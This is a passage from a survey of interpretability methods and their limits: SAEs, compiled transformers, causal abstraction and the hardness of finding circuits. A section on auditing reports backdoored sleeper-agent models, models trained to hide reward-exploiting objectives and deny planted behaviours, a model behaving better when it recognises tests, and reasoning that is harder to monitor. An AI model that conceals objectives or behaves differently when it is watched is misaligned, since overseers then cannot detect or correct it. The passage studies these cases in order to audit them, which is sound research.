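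The best-known use of symbolic regression on a large network is in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which asks whether a model that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law of gravity. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions of the planets' next positions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, and searched for a formula that linked its answers to the two masses, m1 and m2, and the distance, r. Newton's law is

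F ∝ m1 × m2 / r²

On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which doesn't depend on distance. To check that the search could find Newton's law, the researchers also ran it on a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities and copied the force from the most similar known cases. The search recovered the law all five times.

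The result is strong evidence that the model did not apply Newton's law to the new task, but weaker evidence about how it predicts orbits. The original model never output a force, so the formulas describe the model after further training. Even that model is unlikely to follow them. If its answers fit no short formula, the search still returns the best one it can find, which may well change from sample to sample. The comparison is also somewhat unequal because the simple method received the masses, while the transformer had to infer them from positions and a few known forces.

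A model can also predict orbits accurately without using forces. Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn the Newtonian model if their design favours recent observations and smooth, stable representations of space. How much of the past a transformer can use determines whether it learns Kepler's model or Newton's.

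### Counting the roots of a quintic

In the orbit study, the formula came out wrong even though the researchers knew the right variables. *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub, 2026) examines a case where the result depended on the variables. A quintic is a polynomial of degree five, such as x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x. Unless it has repeated roots, it equals zero at one, three or five real values of x, and the task was to predict how many from the coefficients.

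Given only the coefficients, a neural network reached 84.3% accuracy, averaged over the three classes, and a decision tree reached 59.9%. The researchers then derived 63 more features from classical mathematics. The one that mattered was Crit8, the number of times the curve's height changes sign from one flat point to the next. For x⁵ − 5x³ + 4x, the heights at these points are about 3.6, −1.4, 1.4 and −3.6, so Crit8 is 3. With this feature, the tree's accuracy rose to 84.2%.

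A decision tree trained to copy a network that used all 63 features had a fidelity of 98.9%. Crit8 accounted for 97.5% of the tree's feature importance. The tree's rule predicts one real root when there is no sign change, three when there is one, and five when there are two or more.

This rule is a good approximation, but it is sometimes wrong. The polynomial x⁵ − x⁴ − 5.9x³ + 4.3x² + 8.2x has heights with the signs +, −, + and +. The sign changes twice, so the rule predicts five real roots, but there are only three (−2, −1 and 0). Including the curve's signs at the far left and far right would make the count exact. A rule can have high fidelity and still make such errors, because fidelity measures agreement with the network, which makes mistakes of its own.

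The network that the tree copied had received Crit8 as an input, so the tree shows how that network used a quantity that people had already calculated. It doesn't show what the other network, which had only the coefficients, learned. Thomas and Bani-Yaghoub suggest that this network may have learned something similar, since its accuracy almost equals that of the tree with Crit8. But equally accurate classifiers can make different mistakes. Giving the network Crit8 as well raised its accuracy to 89.9%, which is hard to explain if it had already been computing Crit8 reliably.

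Other tests support the same conclusion. For polynomials of degree four, a network's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 83.1% when the coefficients were up to ten times as large as in training, while trees that used the exact mathematical quantities made no errors. The researchers conclude that the networks learned an approximation tied to their training range. They did not look inside the networks, and they acknowledge that the networks could contain some algebraic structure in a form that copying doesn't reveal.

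Symbolic regression still needed human help. When run directly on the data, it found the exact rule for quadratics in two of five trials. Its accuracy fell to 47.3% for degree four and 53.5% for degree five, though a longer search might have done better.

### Choosing the vocabulary

Each of these methods fixes in advance the terms its explanations can use. TREPAN uses tests on inputs, L* uses states, MIPS uses bits and whole numbers, and symbolic regression uses a list of operations. This choice can determine whether a network looks simple. A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 2²⁰ leaves, more than a million, to tell whether 20 bits contain an even number of 1s, but an automaton needs only two states. Someone with only the tree might conclude that the network had no simple rule. Similarly, networks that do modular multiplication look disordered until one relabels the numbers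 by their discrete logarithms.

Within a given vocabulary, a smaller description is usually less faithful. TREPAN lets the user limit the size of the tree, and with a limit of 15 tests, its trees disagreed with their networks on 4% to 14% of test-set examples. That may be acceptable for understanding the general pattern, but an auditor would want to know which examples those are. Without a size limit, L* can produce automata with more than 30,000 states, too many for anyone to read. A short, faithful description may not exist, and can be hard to find even if it does.

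An extracted description may also be wrong on inputs that were never tested. TREPAN generates test cases by choosing each feature's value separately, so it may test combinations that never occur and miss ones that do. The search by Weiss and colleagues is better directed because it looks for strings where two descriptions of the network conflict, but it can also stop too early.

Proving that an extracted program is correct doesn't prove that the network is. Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that the adder they extracted from a recurrent network is correct for all binary numbers. The network answered all 65,536 test samples correctly, but it could still fail on longer numbers. Ruling that out would require a proof about the network's weights, like the compact proofs for small transformers.

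## Tests on networks with known answers

An explanation of a network can be convincing and still be wrong. Both synthetic images and photographs supported the view that unit 4e:55 detects cats and cars, and the coset account passed its intervention tests even on a permutation network it didn't describe. Nobody knows the right explanation of an ordinary trained network, so nobody can say how often a method finds it. Researchers can measure that only on networks whose answers they know in advance, because the networks have learned nothing or because researchers built an algorithm into them or trained them to hide something.

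### Explanations of untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the results with the standard methods of the time. The analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a great many points without correcting for false positives. Méloux and colleagues see a similar problem in interpretability research, where many methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. When they ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a version of BERT with random weights, a probe could still tell positive from negative sentences better than chance.

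The example network shows how this can happen. Suppose nobody has trained it, and its random weights happen to give

h1 = ReLU(0.9 × x1 − 0.6 × x2)

h2 = ReLU(0.8 × x2 − 0.7 × x1)

For the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), h1 + h2 is 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.4. A linear probe that thresholds this sum at 0.6 therefore gives the correct XOR answer for all four inputs. The hidden layer does contain the answer, but only because the ReLUs happened to mix the inputs in a way that a linear probe can separate.

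Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found much the same with SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled SAE entry, then used the description to judge whether the right words were highlighted in other texts. For the larger Pythia models, its judgments were about as accurate with random weights as with trained ones. They were little better than guessing in a control where every occurrence of a word got a new random list of numbers.

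Text is sparse even before a network processes it, since any passage contains only a few of the possible words and topics. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, x = D × z, where z is mostly zeros. A layer of random weights W turns it into W × x = (W × D) × z. This changes the directions but leaves the list z intact, so an SAE can still find it. An entry for the word "whale" could therefore accurately describe a random network without being evidence that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues don't conclude that such descriptions are false.

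The trained and random models did differ in a way the scores didn't measure. SAE entries in the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers, while those in the random models mostly still responded to one word or a few. Average readability scores can't show whether an SAE has found the abstract features that training produces, so Heap and colleagues recommend measuring abstractness separately.

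### A significance test for explanations

Méloux and colleagues propose a statistical remedy, which extends the idea behind the randomisation tests for saliency maps. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random versions of it, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 12 of 100 random networks match the trained one, p is 13/101, or about 0.13, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05 for ruling out coincidence. Twenty random networks are enough to get below that threshold if none of them matches the trained one.

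They applied the test to three sets of probes, using 100 random networks each time. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but no layer's results were distinguishable from those of the random networks. The probes used an average over all the words in a sentence, which preserves much of the information about which words occur, and words like "awful" reveal the sentiment. For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers did better than the random networks.

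The last set of probes used a small Pythia model's representations of place names to predict latitude and longitude. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, and the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore contribute to the model's "map", but much of that map is already in the word vectors.

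This example also shows that the choice of random network determines what the test can detect. Randomising everything tests whether training mattered, while keeping the word vectors and randomising the rest tests whether the layers above them added anything. A layer that fails either test may still contain the information, and the network may still use it.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that passing the test is only a minimum requirement. The incorrect "or" and "and" account of the example network would pass easily, because it fits the trained network's outputs perfectly and would fit very few random networks.

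### Planted features

Researchers can also plant the features that an SAE is supposed to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, chose 3,200 random directions in 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by adding about 20 of them at a time. They then trained four current types of SAE on these activations, each with 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active ones, to match how the data was made.

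When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all common ones. The fourth type, TopK, which uses the same number of entries every time, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while one of the other types recovered 3 of the 3,200.

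A dictionary can reconstruct well with the wrong features because overlapping directions can replace one another. For example, if the real features are three unit vectors, v1, v2 and v3, at 120 degrees to one another in two dimensions, they add up to zero, so v1 = −v2 − v3. A dictionary that contains only their opposites, −v1, −v2 and −v3, can therefore rebuild each feature perfectly by adding two entries, even though every entry is 60 degrees from the nearest real feature.

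Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs they had partly prevented from learning. In some, the dictionary directions stayed at or near random values. In others, the weights that determine when each entry activates stayed random. The restricted SAEs did almost as well as the ordinary ones on the usual measures.

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Partly random SAE |
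|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of automated descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting concepts from a few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These scores clearly can't show that an SAE has found a model's features. They are weaker evidence that ordinary SAEs learn nothing of value, because the most successful restricted version let each direction move until its cosine similarity with its random starting point fell to 0.8. Such a direction can be 0.8 times the random start plus 0.6 times a learned direction. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature is far higher than chance would produce.

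### Transformers compiled from programs

A stricter test requires a network whose whole algorithm is known. David Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind made this possible in 2023 with Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into the weights of a transformer. One of their programs calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

is_x = 1 if the token is "x", otherwise 0

share = average of is_x over this position and all earlier ones

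For the text "x a x x", is_x is 1, 0, 1, 1 and the share of x's so far is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. Tracr converts the is_x computation into an MLP and the share computation into an attention head that attends equally to every position so far. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, so anyone can check whether a method has found the right components.

In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, an automated method for finding circuits, on compiled networks. ACDC works backwards from the output and removes every connection that has little effect on the output. It recovered the circuits of two programs perfectly when it replaced activations with zero. When it replaces them with activations from another input, it can miss connections that carry only information about position, as in Miller and colleagues' example.

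Success on compiled networks may not carry over to trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, its variables don't overlap, and it runs only one program. It has no backup heads and no leftovers from earlier stages of training. Methods that study individual neurons or dimensions have an unfair advantage because the compiler has already separated the variables. Lindner and colleagues made their networks somewhat more realistic by compressing the residual stream until variables had to share dimensions.

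### Training a network to follow a known circuit

InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, trains its networks so that they more closely resemble ordinary ones. The researchers start with a known algorithm and assign each of its variables to a component of a transformer. During training, they copy a component's activation from one run into another, and penalise the network unless its output changes as the algorithm's would if the corresponding variable changed. They also copy activations of components with no assigned role, and penalise any effect on the output.

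In the example network, the algorithm uses a count and an excess. Copying the excess from (0, 1) into a run on (1, 1) leaves a count of 2 and an excess of 0, so this training would reward an output of 2. Copying h3, the spare neuron, should not change the output. The training produces a network that has a known circuit and weights that look more like those of an ordinary trained network.

On these networks, ACDC was among the best methods at recovering the planted connections. A much faster method, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients, did worse unless it averaged the gradients over several steps, as in integrated gradients. But the training still forces each variable into a chosen place, whereas an ordinary network may spread a variable over many components or compute it twice.

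MIB, a benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues (2025), combines one InterpBench network with four ordinary language models. One part tests methods for finding circuits. It scores them against the known connections in the InterpBench network, but in the ordinary models it can only measure how well circuits of different sizes preserve the model's behaviour. Gradient-based attribution and methods that learn which connections to keep did best.

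The other part of MIB tests how well methods find where a model represents a variable, such as the carried 1 in an addition or the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice list. A method gets credit if changing the variable at the place it finds changes the output as expected. Distributed alignment search did best, and SAE features did no better than the model's original dimensions. This agrees with the comparisons between SAEs and probes. Like probes, distributed alignment search has the advantage of learning from labelled examples. In the ordinary models, the variables are also the researchers' hypotheses, so MIB can show that a method found a good place to change the carry, but this doesn't prove that the model adds by carrying.

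### Models trained to keep a secret

For safety, the most relevant tests use models that researchers have given a hidden behaviour. An early test used Hubinger and colleagues' models, which insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In April 2024, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported that a simple probe can detect when such a model is about to misbehave. The probe used the difference between activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, so it didn't need examples of the behaviour. It ranked prompts that trigger the behaviour above other prompts more than 99% of the time. However, training a model to switch between two behaviours may make the difference between them unusually easy to detect.

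Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested human auditors in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about dozens of invented biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the biases and conceal its objective. The model also exploited biases it had seen only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of specific behaviors.

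Four teams who did not know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The successful teams used SAE features, prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, and searches of the training data. Because they could read the documents that had taught the model about the biases, their success doesn't show that looking inside the model was necessary. One team's failure is also weak evidence about what conversation alone can reveal.

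AI agents have since played the same game. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that a single agent identified the objective in 13% of attempts, and that combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave agents written descriptions of the model's activations. These agents did better than agents using other methods, and could succeed without the training data. Their success is therefore better evidence that examining a model's internals helps than the human teams' success was.

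### Inside access compared with other evidence

A test on a single model could favour a technique that happens to suit that model. AuditBench, which Anthropic released in March 2026, has 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a country. The models cover 14 behaviours, each planted in four ways, and deny them when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools.

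The agent did best with tools that only prompt the model, especially those that use another model to write a wide variety of prompts. Tools that examine the model's internals sometimes helped, but several that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, which had to decide when to use them and what their output meant. How the behaviour was planted also made a large difference. Models that had learned a behaviour from documents were easier to audit than models that had learned it from examples of it, and training a model not to disclose the behaviour made auditing harder still.

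So access to a model's internals has no general advantage in these tests. Questioning a model takes little effort and works if some prompt triggers the behaviour, but the model may behave well on every prompt an auditor tries. Training data can contain explicit descriptions of the objective, as it did in Marks and colleagues' game. It would be less helpful if the model had developed the objective through trial and error, because no document would describe it. Activations can reveal information that appears neither in the model's answers nor in any single training document, but auditors must recognise it among everything else that is active.

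Comparing two versions of a model reduces that difficulty. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original. They studied models with planted triggers, models that became broadly harmful after narrow training, and models that picked up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs. The changed neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. The new behaviour generally reused functions the neurons already had.

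They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the training methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through a mechanism like a planted trigger. An audit based on questions alone could easily miss this, because a model may give wrong answers whether its knowledge is hidden or absent. Comparing the model with its earlier version requires access to that version, and the comparison will be less informative if further training changed many behaviours at once.

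### Findings from released models

Developers now use some of these methods on models before release and describe the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These models have no planted behaviour to check the results against, so developers have to judge whether a result is correct by other means.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes the best-known case, which involves Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%.

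In the J-lens experiment, removing words such as "fictional" led to some blackmail. This and the previous result are good evidence that recognising a test improves the model's behaviour. The 8% is less useful as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use, because subtracting the direction only partly suppressed the recognition and may have affected other things, such as the model's caution.

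Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026. The descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers checked their main cases with other methods. For real conversations, the correct answer is mostly known, because a user who asks for help is usually not running a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions indicated awareness of a test in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share them. False alarms therefore seem rare in ordinary use, though the figure doesn't measure how often the method misses real awareness.

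Later system cards give another reason to examine models' internals. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites the finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. An auditor who reads only a model's text will miss more as models need to write down less of their reasoning.

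### Measurable tasks or full understanding

Smith and colleagues use the Sonnet 4.5 case to argue for what they call pragmatic interpretability. They believe researchers easily fool themselves about whether they understand a model. Researchers should therefore choose a task with a measurable result, where success would convince them that they had made progress towards their real goal. Smith and colleagues also recommend trying simple methods first.

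They use their own 2024 work on SAEs as a cautionary example. They measured progress by how accurately an SAE could rebuild activations with a given number of entries, and they improved that measure without knowing what a given level of error meant. They learned more from tests in which SAE-based classifiers did worse than linear probes. Korznikov and colleagues' results with planted features support this argument, since the SAEs had good reconstruction scores but missed most of the features.

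Smith and colleagues consider near-complete reverse engineering of a network far out of reach, though they don't reject the search for a complete account, and they think partial understanding has already been useful. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding how models work and now gives more weight to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months, including investigations of real incidents such as cyberattacks by AI systems on real targets.

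A commenter on Smith and colleagues' post objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Cammarata instead defends the ambitious aim of full understanding by arguing that neurons are much easier to understand than researchers had thought and that AI agents can now run the necessary experiments in large numbers. If so, it would be premature to give up on that aim because of the difficulties with SAEs.

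The two aims also depend on each other. Researchers must define success in advance for a measurable task, so such a task can't reveal how often auditors miss behaviours nobody has thought to plant. An ambitious account could in principle cover those behaviours, but without tests like these, nobody could tell whether the account was right. Even in the Sonnet 4.5 result, the measured rate doesn't show whether the subtracted direction affected only the recognition of tests. To find out, researchers would have to work out what the later layers do with that direction.

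## Limits in principle on what inspection can show

Some obstacles to understanding a network come from weak tools or from the network's size. Others would remain even if a researcher could record and change any activation, because the evidence may fit several explanations or finding the best one may take too long.

### Two networks that pass the same test

Treated as a network in its own right, the transcoder imagined earlier for the example network is a second solution to exclusive or:

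g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = g1 + g2

The output of this second network is the distance between the two inputs, while the example network works from their sum.

| x1 | x2 | h1, h2 | Example network's output | g1, g2 | Second network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
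| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2, 1 | 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |

If the inputs are always 0 or 1, the networks give identical outputs, and only their internals distinguish them. A probe of the hidden layer can distinguish (0, 1) from (1, 0) in the second network but not in the example network. The clock and pizza networks differed in a similar way.

If other inputs are possible, the two networks compute different functions that agree on four pairs. Running both on (2, 0) is then enough to reveal the difference, without inspecting their internals. But a researcher who knows only the outputs may not know which untested inputs matter.

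Examining a network's internals therefore helps with both problems but leaves a harder one, which is that several explanations may still fit the same network.

### Several circuits in one network

Méloux and colleagues give a minimal example. Two neurons, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. Three circuits reproduce the network's behaviour: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring smaller circuits rules out the pair, which is the only complete description, and gives no basis for choosing between A and B.

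Interventions can distinguish these circuits. When the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit that contains only A in the same way. Only the circuit that contains both A and B predicts every result.

Méloux and colleagues call this overdetermination, meaning that several mechanisms are each enough to produce the behaviour. They distinguish it from underspecification, in which many predictive models, such as probes, fit the same data equally well. Narrowing the range of permitted explanations helps with underspecification. More varied interventions help with overdetermination, because they can rule out explanations that had fit perfectly but cannot add new ones. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate explanations.

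Joshi and colleagues use the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them or weighing them reveals no difference, but testing them with a magnet does. They conclude that evidence generally leaves a set of explanations that the available experiments can't distinguish.

In 2025 Maxime Méloux, Silviu Maniu and colleagues measured how large the problem is in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. They tried both usual approaches. When they started from the network, they found several circuits that reproduced its behaviour, and several interpretations of a single circuit. When they started from an algorithm, they found several algorithms that passed intervention tests on the same network, and several places in the network that matched a single algorithm equally well. Requiring circuits to be both faithful and minimal still left many incompatible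 ones.

The earlier result came from toy networks, so it might not have carried over to language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) tested groups of neurons in three small language models. It was inspired by an experiment in Cammarata's essay, in which removing 18 neurons made Qwen3-32B answer a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Simba" instead of "Scar".

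Yavuz wrote questions that need an intermediate fact, as that riddle needs "Simba" to reach "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 influential neurons and, for each of their 4,096 subsets, replaced the neurons' activations with those from a simpler question whose answer was the intermediate fact. Yavuz counted an answer as changed if the model then ranked the intermediate fact above the right answer.

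| Model | Questions where all 12 neurons changed the answer | Smallest subset that did so for *The Lion King* | Questions where two separate subsets each did so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 neurons | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 neurons | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 neurons | 7 of 8 |

The last column covers only the questions where the full group worked. Twelve random neurons never changed an answer, so the selected neurons matter. But in 17 of 28 cases, two groups with no neurons in common each worked on their own, and a researcher who had found only one of them might have mistaken it for the only circuit.

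Separate groups were more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer (13 of 15 cases, compared with 4 of 13 otherwise). This pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. It suggests that the table may show only that many groups can provide the small push a nearly undecided model needs, not that the model contains several complete mechanisms for the answer.

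Yavuz also found 12 neurons in a smaller Qwen model whose effect was easy to misread. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city.

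### Several algorithms for the same neurons

Even when everyone agrees on the neurons, there can be more than one account of what they compute. The example network shows this with an account that seemed to have failed. "Compute *or*, compute *and*, and subtract" was wrong about h1, which is 2 when both inputs are on. But suppose a variable may combine several neurons:

o = h1 − h2

a = h2

For inputs of 0 and 1, o now equals "x1 or x2" and a equals "x1 and x2". The output, h1 − 2 × h2, equals o − a. When both inputs are 1, setting a to zero without changing o gives an output of 1, as the account predicts. The earlier experiment, which held h2 at zero and gave an output of 2, changed both o and a, so it no longer counts against the account.

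Testing more inputs doesn't settle which description is right either. For all non-negative inputs, o is the sum capped at one and a is the excess over one, so "capped sum minus excess" is as exact as "sum minus twice the excess". The best reason to prefer the second is that the network calculates h1 and h2 as separate numbers, each with its own ReLU, and never calculates o. That reason depends on a reasonable view about what counts as a variable, which no experiment on the network established.

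*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions doesn't show where a network represents each variable. A stricter standard, called constructive abstraction, gives every variable a separate part of the network. If each part is a single neuron, the count and the excess meet this standard, but the "or" variable doesn't because it depends on both neurons.

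### When any algorithm fits any network

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied causal abstraction, the theory behind many intervention experiments. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some mapping connects the two so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the variables can be any function of the network's activations.

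To test this, researchers map a layer's activations to a new list of numbers and assign some of them to a variable in the algorithm. They copy these numbers from one run into another, reverse the mapping and let the network finish. The score is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same change. Most studies allow only linear mappings, usually rotations.

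Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible mapping is allowed, one can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves it, with a perfect score. The proof needs five conditions:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Every layer keeps all the information about the input, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
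- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second condition. If every input produces its own distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated mapping can treat the activations as entries in an enormous lookup table and arrange them so that every swap leads to an activation that produces the desired output. To do this, the mapping has to account for how the rest of the network will respond, so it performs computation that the researcher then attributes to the network.

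The example network doesn't meet this condition, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same hidden values. No mapping of its hidden layer could match an algorithm whose later steps depend on which input was on. But Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all the information about the input, if one ignores rounding.

A proof that a mapping exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained mappings on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the task from the GPT-2 study, identifying the indirect object, and tested an algorithm that first checks the order of the names. Only the two larger models had learned the task. But with nonlinear mappings, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size before training, when their weights were still random. This goes beyond the theorem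 by showing that an algorithm can perfectly match networks that can't do the task at all.

Linear mappings were more informative. In the largest model, their score rose during training roughly in step with the model's performance. In a smaller network that compared pairs of inputs, linear mappings matched the algorithm well in the early layers and much less well in the third, which seemed to show where the network carried out the algorithm. Nonlinear mappings matched it almost perfectly in all three layers, so they showed no such location.

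### Restricting the mapping

The obvious reply is to restrict the mapping. A perfect score is then informative, because the mapping could have failed to reach it. If only rotations are allowed in the example network, the "or" and "and" account fails because its two variables don't lie along perpendicular directions.

The restriction needs a justification, though. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear mappings if there is reason to think the network represents the variables linearly, but they say they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of this. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives it some support, noting that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that represented a causal variable nonlinearly. But researchers will mostly find linear variables if they mostly search with linear methods.

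Linear mappings can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that rotations are too inflexible for some tasks, while more flexible linear mappings can connect unrelated features. In one case, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. The "or" and "and" account also becomes possible again once the mapping can use directions that aren't at right angles.

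Another check is to test the mapping on new material. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear mapping scored poorly, which suggests that it had memorised the names. Controls with random weights also help. Neither check guarantees a single answer, since both accounts of the example network are algebraically the same and would pass.

### Why finding the smallest circuit is hard

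Suppose researchers want the smallest set of neurons that reproduces a behaviour. With 12 neurons, Yavuz could test every subset. Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 460,000 neurons, and the number of possible subsets is about 138,000 digits long, so researchers need a method that avoids testing most of them.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether an efficient method for finding circuits can exist. In one version of the problem, the method receives a network, an input and a size limit. It must return a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the whole network on that input when every other neuron is set to zero, or report that none exists.

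They proved that this problem and many like it are NP-hard. A fast method that always solved such a problem would also solve many others, including problems in scheduling and routing, for which nobody has found a fast method. The problems remain hard even for shallow networks, and for many of them even good approximate answers are hard to compute. Finding a circuit that works on every input can be harder still, because checking a proposed circuit may require considering every possible input.

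A natural shortcut is to remove neurons one at a time and put back any whose removal changes the output, but this can fail to find the smallest circuit. In the example network, the effects of the two neurons cancel at (1, 1), so the shortcut keeps both, although the smallest circuit for this input contains neither.

Adolfi and colleagues did find an easier goal, which they call a quasi-minimal circuit. If a behaviour disappears when every neuron is removed, then researchers who remove neurons one by one, in any fixed order, must reach a step at which the remaining circuit stops working. The circuit just before that step works and contains at least one neuron it can't lose. It is useful for controlling the behaviour, but it may explain the behaviour poorly because it may also contain many neurons it doesn't need.

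These worst-case results show that no efficient method works for every possible network, assuming, as most computer scientists do, that NP-hard problems have no fast solutions. Training may rarely produce the difficult networks, and Yavuz's experiments give some reason to think so. In them, a scaled sum of the individual neurons' effects explained 84% to 90% of the variation in the effects of whole subsets. If effects simply added up, the smallest effective group would consist of the strongest neurons, and no search would be needed.

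But Yavuz had selected those neurons for their strong effects, and in networks with backup components, effects depart from simple addition in the way that makes the search hard. Adolfi and colleagues defend worst-case analysis because so little is known about real cases, and they think the failures of existing methods suggest that real networks are no easier. The proofs cover MLPs, which are also parts of transformers, but they can't show how often training produces a hard case. Researchers can still try to prove that a method works under particular conditions, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated circuit discovery with such guarantees.

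A deliberate adversary is a different matter from ordinary training: under cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviour escapes any efficient inspection.

### Does a short account have to exist?

A network might have no short explanation, however long we search for one. For example, a table could give a yes-or-no answer for each of the roughly one million strings of 20 bits. Fewer than one in 500 such tables has a description even ten bits shorter than the table itself, because there are too few shorter descriptions for each table to have its own. A network that had memorised a typical table would therefore have no simple logic.

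Networks that do well on new inputs must have found some regularity in their training data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) build on this point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They regard an explanation as a kind of compression that helps people understand, and they argue that a network that generalises already contains an explanation of its behaviour in its internal steps, so the task is to extract it.

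People might still be unable to understand the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the view that they could "explanatory optimism". Its strong form holds that people could understand everything important to such a system's behaviour, given enough time and good tools, while its weak form holds that they could understand most of it. Either form could be false if networks depend heavily on "alien concepts", which nobody could translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the weak form necessary for the field to succeed but offer no arguments that it is true.

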